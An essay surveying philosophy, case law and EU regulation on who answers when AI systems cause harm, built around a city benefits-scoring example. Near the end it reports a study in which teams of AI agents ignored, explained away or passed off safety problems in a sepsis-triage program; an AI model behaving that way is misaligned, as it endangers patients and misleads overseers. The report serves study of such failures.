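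Meanwhile, the people who could do something about the images said little. xAI brushed off journalists who asked about them, and Musk made no statement, according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. The Times (2026) found that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in an earlier nine-day period. On 8 January X, the social network where Grok posts, limited image generation to paying users, and the number fell significantly. X later said it would no longer let people prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. So the company had considerable control over what Grok produced, and headlines that presented Grok as apologetic drew attention away from that.

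A second reason to deny that AI is responsible is that it has nothing at stake. A person who has to answer for a mistake can lose a job, a friend or her self-respect, which gives her a reason to be more careful. The software that produced the claimant's score can lose nothing, even if she loses her home because of it. Vallor and Vierkant think the real gap is this unequal vulnerability between people and the systems that affect them. Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*, which outlines a doctoral project they supervise, calls it "a critical imbalance".

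*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* leaves open whether a machine could ever feel pain. Suppose that a scientist replaced a person's nerve cells one at a time, over a month, with microchips that did exactly the same job. It is not obvious that the person would at some point stop feeling pain, or therefore that a machine could never feel it. But feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine morally responsible, since dogs feel pain and we do not hold a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

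### Arguments for holding AI responsible

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. It must be able to respond to its surroundings, change its state without an outside trigger, and change the rules by which it does so. If its actions can do good or harm, they call it "accountable", meaning that it is a source of moral action. They do not claim that it is responsible in the sense that requires intentions. On their view, engineers could censure a harmful system by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. This might protect the next claimant, but it would not give the first one an explanation or money for rent.

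Christian List compares AI systems to companies and other organised groups. A company doesn't have a mind the way a person does, yet people hold companies responsible. List thinks an AI system could in principle be held responsible too, if it could make moral judgements about its options and act on them, and had the relevant knowledge and control. If List is right, the third premise is false for such a system and the gap disappears, as *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* points out. One weakness of the comparison is that a company consists of people who can feel ashamed of what it did, and usually has money to pay for it, while the city's scoring system has neither.

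A more practical proposal would give an AI system something to lose. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can assign separately, not as a fact to discover. A society could make an AI agent subject to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it sign contracts without deciding whether it is conscious. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be no person to sue. Maritime law handles a similar problem by letting a court arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach and sell it to pay a judgment. Leibo and colleagues suggest a court could likewise seize the agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

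Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, interpret the ship differently. In the 1828 American case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, nobody thought the wine had done anything wrong. Suing an object lets a court settle claims against everyone with an interest in it, including people the court cannot find. Alexander and colleagues add that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter, but they expect this to become harder to maintain as the systems become more independent and humanlike.

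The ship also works as a defendant because ships are valuable. An AI agent that holds $50,000 and does $2 million of damage could pay its victims 2.5% of what they lost. If the law let companies treat such agents as the only responsible party, they would have a reason to give risky work to agents with almost no money. The proposal therefore makes most sense for an agent that has no owner. The city's system has an owner and a user, and both are easy to identify.

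A Canadian tribunal has considered a company's attempt to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

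In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is his summary, though people often quote it as Air Canada's own words. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 for the difference in fares plus interest and fees.

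Rivers had to decide whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care over what it told customers. That did not require knowing how the chatbot had produced its answer or whether anyone could have predicted it, and Air Canada had not explained what kind of chatbot it was. The decision shows how little a company gains by blaming its software. It does not refute a theory about moral blame, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and concerns liability. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that by July 2026 courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay when chatbots invented policies.

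### Whether someone has to be to blame

The fourth premise is persuasive largely because of how people react to harm. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher argued that people tend to look for someone who deserves punishment. As robots cause more harm, he argued, people will increasingly find no one who does, because robots can't deserve punishment and their makers and users often won't. Danaher called this a "retribution gap". Unlike Matthias's gap, it is a mismatch between people's desire to punish and what anyone deserves. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the related objection that military robots leave "no appropriate subject of punishment".

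Some evidence supports the psychological part of this argument. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a study in which people in the United States, Japan and Germany judged a version of Sparrow's case. They were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

Danaher saw a danger that people would punish scapegoats, but also an opportunity for those who think criminal justice relies too much on retribution. If newspapers reported the case of the stolen phone, for example, the city council might be tempted to make the caseworker a scapegoat and dismiss her, although she had spent an hour on the file and phoned three times.

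Danaher later went further and argued that some gaps are worth having. Some choices are tragic, in that every option wrongs someone, and whoever makes them may carry heavy guilt. An official who has to decide which of two families gets the only vacant flat might reasonably prefer to leave the decision to a machine. The alternative is "responsibilisation", Danaher's term for accepting that the choice is one's own and living with the consequences. Danaher thinks this is sometimes right but that the burden can be too heavy. Lang and colleagues adopt responsibilisation for their own purposes.

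This is a reasonable case for sparing people some kinds of guilt, but a poor reason to excuse the city, because stopping an honest person's rent money is usually a mistake rather than a tragic choice. Officials who delegate a decision because they would find it painful are also under less pressure to make it less painful, for example by finding a second flat.

Peter Königs (2022) doubts that responsibility gaps are the problem others take them to be. He argues that people who worry about them have not said clearly enough when such gaps occur or shown why they would be bad. He finds neither the fear of harmful consequences nor Sparrow's appeal to the ethics of war convincing.

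*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what blame is for. One purpose is to prevent the harm from happening again, but a programmer can do that by repairing the system, even if nobody deserves punishment. Another is to affirm that the victim matters, and the chapter suggests that a funeral can do this for a dead soldier even if nobody was to blame for the death.

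Prevention does depend on responsibility in the sense of a role, because a programmer can repair the system only if someone has the job of finding the fault and paying for the repair. The funeral example is less convincing as an answer to Sparrow, who thinks the relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill and why. They could learn from an investigation how the weapon came to fire and who sent it, but that may be only part of what they want.

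Lang and colleagues follow List, who would accept a new AI technology only if people can fill the responsibility gaps it creates. They contrast this with Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's view that large enough benefits can justify a gap in war. *When to fill responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) proposes more specific conditions for filling a gap. The harm should be more than trivial, and the gap should be either unavoidable or worth permitting. It must be possible to address the harm, and doing so must achieve something responsibility is meant to achieve. There must also be reasons to call on a particular person, and no other way of achieving the same good.

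The claimant with the stolen phone seems to meet most of these conditions. Losing her rent money is serious, the city may have good reasons to keep a careful system, repaying her would repair much of the harm, and the city is the obvious body to ask. The last condition is less clear, because if a public fund repaid her within a day and sent her a full explanation, Da Silva's proposal might not require anyone to take responsibility for the error.

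### Four gaps and how to close them

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "responsibility". According to Rigley, Heinrichs thinks that AI ethics would do better without the general term and should ask separately about accountability, liability and praise or blame. Each person could then answer for a specific contribution, so a data scientist might answer for a bias in the training data but not for every output of the system. Separating these questions would clear up a good deal, because Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, and a reply to him that works for one may not work for the other. A claimant can still reasonably ask "Who is responsible?", and someone at city hall should help her make the question more precise.

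Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* attributes the culpability gap, which concerns moral blame and legal liability, to Matthias and Sparrow. The "moral accountability" gap is close to a lack of answerability. The table applies all four gaps to the city.

| Gap | What is missing | Example at city hall | What could close it |
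|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame or is liable | Every precaution fails and an honest claimant loses her rent money | Law can close the part about liability, but not the part about blame |
| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their part in what happened | The caseworker cannot say why she stopped the payment | Design: a score that staff can question, and a rule that they cite their own evidence |
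| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their use of power to the public | Officials tell the council that the firm's method is a trade secret | Institutions and law: auditors, public hearings and contracts that allow inspection |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | The firm's engineers think that wrongful suspensions are the city's concern | Institutions: training, clear roles and enough time to do the job |

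Design can also narrow the culpability gap. One approach is "meaningful human control", which Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define by two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands how it works and what is morally at stake (tracing). *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* applies the idea to cars. At city hall, tracking would mean that a payslip proving the claimant's innocence lowers her score. Tracing would require a named official who knows the error rate and has agreed to the rule that a confirmed flag stops payment.

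An official who approves a careless rule is to blame for the harm it causes. But if the rule was careful and harm still happened, no one is at fault under any design, and blaming someone would be unjust.

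## Being answerable without being at fault

Even if every precaution fails and nobody deserves blame for the claimant's lost rent, someone may still owe her more than the money, as an accident described by the philosopher Bernard Williams suggests. A child darts into the road, and a lorry driver runs over and kills him. In Sussman's (2014) retelling in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, the driver was sober, attentive and travelling at a safe speed. Williams thought we would still expect him to feel something like self-reproach, which he called "agent-regret". It differs from the regret a passer-by can feel about the child's death because it is regret at having killed him, which only the driver can feel.

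Suppose the driver tells the parents that the death was bad luck and has nothing to do with him. It was bad luck, but the parents would be right to be outraged. The philosopher Susan Wolf calls the driver's reaction "appalling", and it seems fair to blame him for it even though it would be unfair to blame him for the crash.

The case is puzzling because three plausible claims conflict: the driver did nothing wrong, he owes the parents something because of the death, and people owe something for a harm only if they did wrong. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener presents a similar "Lorry Driver Paradox" in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), and Kiener (2025) makes it the starting point of a book on responsibility and AI. His solution is that people can be answerable for a harm without being at fault.

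### Strict moral answerability

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, gives two conditions that together are enough to make a person morally answerable for a harm:

1. The person caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
2. The person had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

The driver meets both conditions, because he killed the child and anyone who drives has to guard against hitting people. Without the second condition, the company that supplies electricity to the city's computers would have to answer for every wrongful suspension, because it helps to cause them, even though it has no obligation to guard against them.

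Kiener calls this kind of answerability strict because it doesn't depend on fault. The word comes from strict liability, under which a court can hold people liable however careful they were. Kiener's driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care, but he still has to answer to the parents. He should explain what he did, acknowledge his part in the death and assure them that he took their child's safety seriously. A few sentences may be enough. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear from the driver himself that he was careful, even if the police have already told them.

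Kiener supports this with an idea from John Gardner. Suppose a mother has good reason to take her children to the beach, but an emergency keeps her at work. Gardner holds that her reason "does not evaporate" just because she was justified in not acting on it. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or, if that is impossible, making it up to them in some other way.

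The parallel with the driver isn't exact, because the mother did not do what she had reason to do, whereas the driver took all the care anyone could ask of him. Kiener replies that the driver's precautions were meant to keep pedestrians safe, and they failed to do so. The argument seems to work better if the driver's basic reason was to avoid killing anyone, and careful driving was only the means. Then he failed to do what he had reason to do, through no fault of his own, and the reason still applies to him.

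The next best thing must at least avoid what Kiener calls "expressive harm", the further injury of treating the victim as if he did not matter. When the driver answers to the parents, he recognises that they have a claim on him. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what people expect of the driver, but admits that it isn't conclusive proof. Ordinary kindness does not fully explain the expectation, because a passer-by ought to be kind to the parents too, yet they could not demand that he justify his conduct.

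### Carol and Dan

AI accidents usually involve more people than the lorry driver's accident did. Kiener imagines a self-driving car that crashes even though Carol, the lead engineer, and Dan, the user, both took proper care. Who has to answer for the crash depends on how their actions combined.

In one version, an anomaly in Carol's software and the settings Dan chose both make the car accelerate, and either alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds both answerable and compares them to two assassins whose bullets strike the same victim at the same moment. If each assassin could excuse himself by pointing out that the other bullet was also fatal, nobody would be responsible for the murder.

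In another version, Dan's settings make the car accelerate. If they hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have. Only Dan answers for the crash, because Carol's backup never activated. She may have to answer separately for having built a faulty backup.

Kiener thinks AI accidents are most often like a third version. Carol's software speeds up the car when the road looks clear, but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has bought tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, so Carol and Dan each contributed to it, and Kiener holds both answerable. The claimant's case is similar, because the flag, the caseworker's confirmation and the city's rule stopped her payments only together.

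The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, because the involvement of other people is no excuse. On this view, Carol and Dan don't each bear only half the responsibility because two people were involved. Compensation can be divided. If the claimant lost $600, three parties could pay her $200 each. But the city would still have to explain its whole decision, even if it paid only a third of the money.

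The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that responsibility should be proportionate to a person's causal contribution. Kiener objects that part of her argument confuses partly causing an outcome with causing part of it. If two assassins each shoot a man, and he dies only because of the two bullets combined, each assassin partly caused his whole death rather than causing half of it.

Bernstein's principle is also hard to apply, as she recognises. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol contributes less in the fog than in the version where her software was enough to crash the car. If it means making a difference, she contributes more in the fog, because the crash there would not have happened without her. Kiener allows that a larger contribution may strengthen someone's duty to answer, or give others a reason to ask that person first. But he thinks a person either is answerable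 or isn't, and even a tiny contribution can be enough.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks a great many people will meet the conditions for answerability, whereas Matthias worried that nobody would meet the conditions for responsibility. A crash like Carol and Dan's might involve engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and executives, all with some obligation to guard against crashes. Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance".

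It leads to a dilemma. Suppose 60 people at the firm and 15 at city hall contributed to the claimant's suspension. She can't question 75 people while she is trying to avoid eviction. But if she picks one engineer, he can fairly ask why she chose him and not the other 74.

Kiener's solution is for a suitably placed party to take responsibility openly. For example, the head of the benefits office could write to the claimant and promise to answer for what happened. Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch had already argued that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. The main objection was that a declaration can't create responsibility out of nothing. But the declaration doesn't have to create any if the head of the office was already answerable along with many others. It only permits the claimant to bring her questions to the head of the office, who can then no longer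 complain of being singled out.

This works only if someone volunteers, and 75 people may each wait for another to do it. Before switching the system on, the city could prevent this by naming the official who will answer for wrongful suspensions and making that duty a condition of the job. The wrong person might also volunteer, such as a junior caseworker protecting her managers or a firm hoping to end the questions. Whoever takes responsibility should be able to find out what happened and get it changed, and the others should still have to answer any questions from the claimant that only they can settle.

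The dilemma also seems less severe than Kiener suggests. Choosing one party isn't arbitrary if there is a good reason for it, and the claimant has good reasons to start with the city, which made the rule and holds her file. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) similarly call the problem "tractable", because it is about the order in which to question people who are all answerable.

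### Moral entanglement

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, reaches similar duties by a different argument. In the paper's example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents are not to blame in the way they would be if they had poured it themselves, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they did not understand something about being parents.

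Goetze calls the parents' connection to what the child did "moral entanglement". This arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins, as with parents who have shaped a child's character. Developers are entangled with an AI system in much the same way, because they choose its training data, set its goals and decide when its training is finished. On this view, developers should take responsibility for the harm the system does even if they are not to blame. That may, depending on the case, mean apologising, compensating the victims, explaining what happened and changing the system.

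In a later essay for the Blog of the APA, *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), Goetze applies this to a system that decides loan applications. Its developers and the bank staff who run it should explain its decisions, and replace it if nobody can explain them. That is stricter than Buijsman's position, which would allow an opaque system as long as the person who makes the decision can give independent reasons for it.

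Entanglement can cover people whom Kiener's conditions leave out. Suppose a new head of the benefits office starts work the week after the claimant's payments stop. She did not contribute to the suspension, but most people would expect her to apologise for it on the city's behalf, and her connection to the office explains why.

The weakness of Goetze's account is that entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. This seems to imply that an engineer who loves her work owes the claimant more than a colleague who works only to pay the mortgage. The claimant would reasonably think that the engineers' feelings about the job make no difference to what they owe. Kiener's account avoids this problem because it depends on what people did and what they had to guard against.

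### Restitution without a culprit

A more practical proposal is to compensate people without first deciding who was at fault, as officials could do after a strange error. Organisations that use AI should set up a restitution scheme in advance, because victims may need help long before an investigation ends. They should still investigate, because some errors result from carelessness.

Fairness is one reason to treat this as a duty rather than generosity. Suppose even a very careful version of the city's system wrongly stops the payments of 40 people a year, and each loses $600. Repaying them costs $24,000, or 24 cents for each of the 100,000 claims. The city chose the system to benefit the public as a whole, and knew that a few honest people would lose money because of it. It is hard to see why those 40 people should bear the whole cost when the city could spread it so thinly.

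But restitution alone would return the claimant's money without telling her why it had stopped. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* draws on restorative justice and the law of civil wrongs for better ways to respond to people who cause harm without being at fault. Restorative justice often brings the person who caused the harm together with those who suffered it. The paper argues that the response should not blame someone who was not at fault. This matters for the caseworker too, who may feel terrible about the suspension, because it would be unjust for a meeting to treat her as a wrongdoer.

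### Answering for an AI agent

Baum and colleagues extend strict answerability to AI agents. In their main example, the head of a research group has an agent that manages her correspondence. It handles dozens of messages an hour, so she can't approve each one without losing the benefit of having an agent. She sets out in advance what it is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must consult her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the instructions.

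Over several weeks, the agent declines so many meetings that one student loses contact with her supervisor. On Baum and colleagues' account, the head of the group must answer for this even though she did not foresee or control any particular refusal. The relevant questions are whether her instructions protected the interests her role required her to protect, and whether she checked the results often enough.

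She can justify the refusals if a deadline was more urgent. If her instructions should have given students priority, she may still have an excuse, for example that she could not reasonably have known the agent would treat their requests as routine. She can deny that the agent caused the harm, or argue that preventing it was outside her role. If none of these replies is true, she should acknowledge what happened and apologise. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent ranked the messages as it did.

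If the instructions were sound and the agent failed to follow them, the company providing it must also answer. Baum and colleagues hold that the user and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm. They treat compensation as a separate question, so their account still needs something like the restitution scheme.

### Whether this is moral responsibility

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. A harm reflects someone's judgement if they still endorse their reason for acting afterwards, or if it makes sense for them to look back and change how they make decisions. The driver had no reason for hitting the child that he could endorse, and he has nothing to change about how he makes decisions. Shoemaker adds that people are answerable for something only if they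 had the opportunity, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against it. The driver had no such opportunity, because he could not have foreseen that the child would run out.

Kiener replies, and Baum and colleagues agree, that the driver also had an earlier opportunity to respond to the reasons against killing pedestrians. Before the accident, he could check his brakes and keep his speed down. Shoemaker could answer that the driver did all this, so his judgement was sound and he has nothing left to answer for. But the parents are entitled to ask whether he did, and a good answer doesn't show that they had no right to one.

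Some of this dispute may be about the word "responsibility". Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, argues that the most basic disagreement among theorists of responsibility is over the role of deserved harm. Kiener would not say that the careful driver deserves to suffer. The driver is therefore not responsible if the word means deserving some kind of suffering for what one did, but he is responsible if it can also mean owing someone an answer.

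Whether strict answerability is called "responsibility" affects whether a responsibility gap remains. But a gap also requires that someone ought to be responsible. Kiener therefore argues that strict answerability could close the gap even if it isn't true moral responsibility, because it could give people what they needed responsibility for. He challenges those who believe in gaps to say what would still be missing once people had a fair and workable way of making one another answer.

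One might reply that blame would be missing. Goetze notes that people use blame to tell wrongdoers they acted badly and to push them to do better. An explanation may do neither. A firm that hid a known fault could answer every claimant and keep selling the same system. Kiener accepts that blame may be appropriate when people's answers show that someone was at fault. *The risks of autonomous machines* also allows for blame, arguing that a machine's harms are either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators.

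Kiener's suggestion that answerability could remove the need for blame is therefore too strong as a general claim. It is much more convincing when everyone was careful, because then there is no bad conduct to condemn. The claimant usually can't know at the start whether anyone was careless, so it makes sense for her to ask for an answer first.

### What careful parties owe the claimant

The claimant with the merged record and the stolen phone stopped receiving payments although everyone had been careful. The firm, the city and the caseworker are all answerable under Kiener's conditions. When we include the duties that Goetze and the case for restitution add, each owes her something different.

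| | Account | Acknowledgement | Repair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm (developer) | How the system came to rely on the merged record, and what its tests had shown about mistaken identity | Its flag helped to stop her payments | Help the city find other people with merged records | Add a check for merged records and warn its other customers |
| City (deployer) | Why it uses the system, and why it stopped paying when it could not reach her | She did nothing wrong, and the city withheld money she was entitled to | Repay the money and any late fees at once, and explain the mistake to her landlord | Find another way to reach people before it stops their payments |
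| Caseworker (operator) | What the file seemed to show, and how she tried to check it | She made the decision that stopped the payments | Correct the file and restart the payments | Tell her colleagues how to spot the same mistake |

The claimant shouldn't have to collect these answers from three places. The city can put them in one letter and offer her an optional meeting. The caseworker's part may be only a few sentences. The caseworker should not have to pay anything herself, because she did her job properly and the risk came from a scheme the city chose to run. The firm and the city can settle any disagreement about how to split the bill after the claimant has her money.

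## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and others

The city can put everyone's answers in one letter only if it knows who did what. Suppose the system flags honest people whose employers file wage records late. A data scientist at the firm chose the income mismatch as a warning sign. A tester recorded the problem with late filers, but a sales manager left it out of the summary for customers. At city hall, a buyer never asked about the problem, a manager allowed two minutes per file, and a caseworker clicked "confirm". Each of them can truthfully say somebody else could have prevented the harm.

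In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people each contribute a part. Thompson, who was writing about government officials, argued against simply blaming whoever is at the top, which can be unfair to someone who knew nothing, or blaming the organisation as a whole, which excuses every member. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether that official had a good excuse, such as ignorance or pressure from above. Porter and colleagues consider AI an especially bad case of the problem because so many people influence how a system behaves.

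### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that the problem of many hands was one of four barriers to accountability in computing. Another was the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, which makes the harm they do seem unavoidable, so nobody asks whether more careful testing would have caught them. A third was blaming the computer. A claimant who is told "the system stopped your payments" may accept that as a full explanation. The last was ownership without liability. A firm can own its software, forbid a city that uses it from inspecting the code, and still disclaim all responsibility for what the software does.

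In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Nissenbaum, A. Feder Cooper, Emanuel Moss and Benjamin Laufer argue that machine learning has made all four barriers worse. More people are involved, because developers build on data, software libraries and models made by others. Bugs are also harder to tell from ordinary statistical error. Like Bovens, they treat accountability as a relation, so someone has to settle who must answer to whom, and for what.

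The city may not know everyone who contributes to the system. The firm might rent a language model from a cloud company to read employers' letters, and the cloud company might buy labelled data from a contractor abroad. Wrongful flags might rise the morning after the cloud company updates its model, but the city has no contract with that company and may not know it is involved. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) call such arrangements algorithmic supply chains, and the point beyond which a party cannot see the rest of the chain its "accountability horizon". The city could require the firm to list its suppliers and announce their changes, though a large cloud company may refuse a small customer's terms.

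*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the responsibility gap attributed to AI is one of two older problems. Either it is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, or we have to stop looking for responsible individuals and accept that groups can be responsible agents. Which of these applies depends on how one understands AI agency.

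Most of the city's difficulties fit the first option. But a landlord might write, train and run a tenant-screening program alone, and it might reject someone because of a strange error that no careful person would have foreseen. It would still be unclear whether anyone was to blame. The rejected tenant would have only the landlord to ask, even if the landlord and the program were counted as a group. The problem of many hands therefore seems to explain much of the responsibility gap, but not all of it.

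### Five rules for dividing responsibility

Suppose late filing causes 200 wrongful flags a year, and the tester's warning remained only in a technical annex that nobody at city hall read. The city saves $2 million a year by using the system and pays the firm $400,000. The firm could add a check for late filing at a one-time cost of $30,000, which would protect claimants in every city it supplies. Alternatively, the city could phone all 2,780 people the system flags each year, which would cost $27,800 a year at $10 a call.

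There are at least five plausible rules for deciding who bears most of the responsibility. The table splits one of them, capacity, into the capacity to prevent the harm and the capacity to repair it.

| Rule | Points mainly to | Why | Drawback if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | City | It decided that a confirmed flag stops payment | A party can escape by handing its decisions to someone else |
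| Knowledge | Firm | Its tester found the problem | A party can escape by not testing |
| Benefit | City, then firm | The city saves money and the firm earns a fee | Someone can benefit without having done anything wrong |
| Capacity to prevent | Firm | One check would protect claimants in many cities | The most competent party gets the most work |
| Capacity to repair | City | Only the city can restart payments | A party that can help may have had no part in the harm |
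| Assigned role | Caseworker | Checking flags is her job | Whoever has the most power writes the roles |

The rules disagree partly because they suit different purposes. Blame requires both control and knowledge, which includes what a careful party would have found out. The city had the annex, so it can't plead ignorance. The firm buried a warning it should have put on the first page. Both are to blame, and neither can reduce its share by pointing to the other, because a party can be fully responsible without being solely responsible.

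The cost of compensation is better divided according to who benefits from the system, especially when nobody was careless. Preventing the next wrongful flag should fall mainly to whoever is most able to do it, and the firm should add its check even if a court or a council later decides that the city was more at fault. Roles help the claimant work out whom to approach, but they are a poor basis for blame, because here the blame would fall on the caseworker, who had the least power to change anything.

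### Whether a role is fair

An organisation can make the role rule less unfair by assigning roles properly. Porter and colleagues' four tests, which the caseworker's role failed because it allowed only two minutes per file, apply equally to a contract between organisations.

Suppose the firm's contract says that "the customer shall ensure appropriate use". This is unclear, because the city might think it refers to data protection while the firm thinks it covers every wrongful flag. A clause making the city responsible for verifying the model's accuracy would be clear, but the city could not do this without access to the test data. Porter and colleagues give the similar example of expecting a person to take over a self-driving car instantly. It seems right to hold a party to a duty that only it can perform, even if it has signed that duty away.

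A role should also suit its context, which partly means putting the most effort into the most harmful risks. A city fails this test if it makes its reviewers spend a day on the wording of letters and an hour on wrongful suspensions. Finally, a role must not conflict with the holder's other duties. Porter and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to deliver a product on time although it isn't yet acceptably safe. The firm's tester would be in that position if her bonus depended on the launch date. Her manager, who created the conflict, would then share responsibility for any warning she withheld.

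### Duties under the EU AI Act

If the city were in the European Union, the AI Act would divide some of this responsibility by giving separate duties to the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, includes some systems that govern access to essential public services in that category. The Act itself mentions systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, so the city's system would probably count as high-risk.

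| | Provider (the firm) | Deployer (the city) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test the system, document it, write instructions and design it so that people can oversee it | Assess its effects on fundamental rights, and choose overseers with the training and authority to do the job |
| During use | Monitor how it performs after sale | Follow the instructions, check that the data it feeds in is suitable, keep logs and tell people that it is using the system on them |
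| When something goes wrong | Correct or withdraw the system and report serious incidents | Stop using it if it poses a risk, warn the provider and the authorities, and explain its part in a decision to the person affected |

This division mostly assigns responsibility according to control, so the firm answers for the system's design and the city for its use. The requirement that overseers have training and authority also resembles Porter and colleagues' test of whether a role is achievable. A provider must have a written agreement with most companies that supply components for its system, which should make some of the supply chain visible.

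The city takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. Nightly retraining on caseworkers' decisions might count as a substantial modification, unless the firm had planned for the retraining and covered it in the original assessment. A city that customises its software could legally become a developer without realising it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the city and the firm would have to write most of these duties into their contract.

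### Four roles inside a developer

Dividing duties between organisations still leaves many hands inside each one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, addresses this for the most powerful models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the relevant commitment. Under Measure 8.1, a developer must allocate four responsibilities:

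- *Risk ownership* means managing the risk, and would suit the executive in charge of the model.
- *Support and monitoring* means helping the owner and keeping track of how well the process works, perhaps through a chief risk officer.
- *Assurance* means checking whether the arrangements are adequate, as an internal or external auditor might.
- *Oversight* means supervising all of this, usually from the board.

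The developer must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. The report focuses on Measure 8.1 as the one most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist.

The firm that sells fraud scores would not fall under this part of the code, but the city could borrow the idea. The head of the benefits office would own the risk of wrongful suspensions, an analyst would count them each month, an auditor would check a sample of files, and a council committee would question all three. Separating these roles is useful because the head of the office has a reason to want a low count. But if nobody is sure who owns the risk, each may assume that another is dealing with the problem.

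### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others who could help are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in AI agents.

In one experiment, agents used 400 synthetic patient records to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even if the program treated nobody without sepsis, the average cost would have been (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

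The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's, a difference of roughly 16 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the two least capable ones. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so the gap did not always grow with capability.

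Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe. When they found a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work could also do damage, but in this case nobody's task included the patients as a whole.

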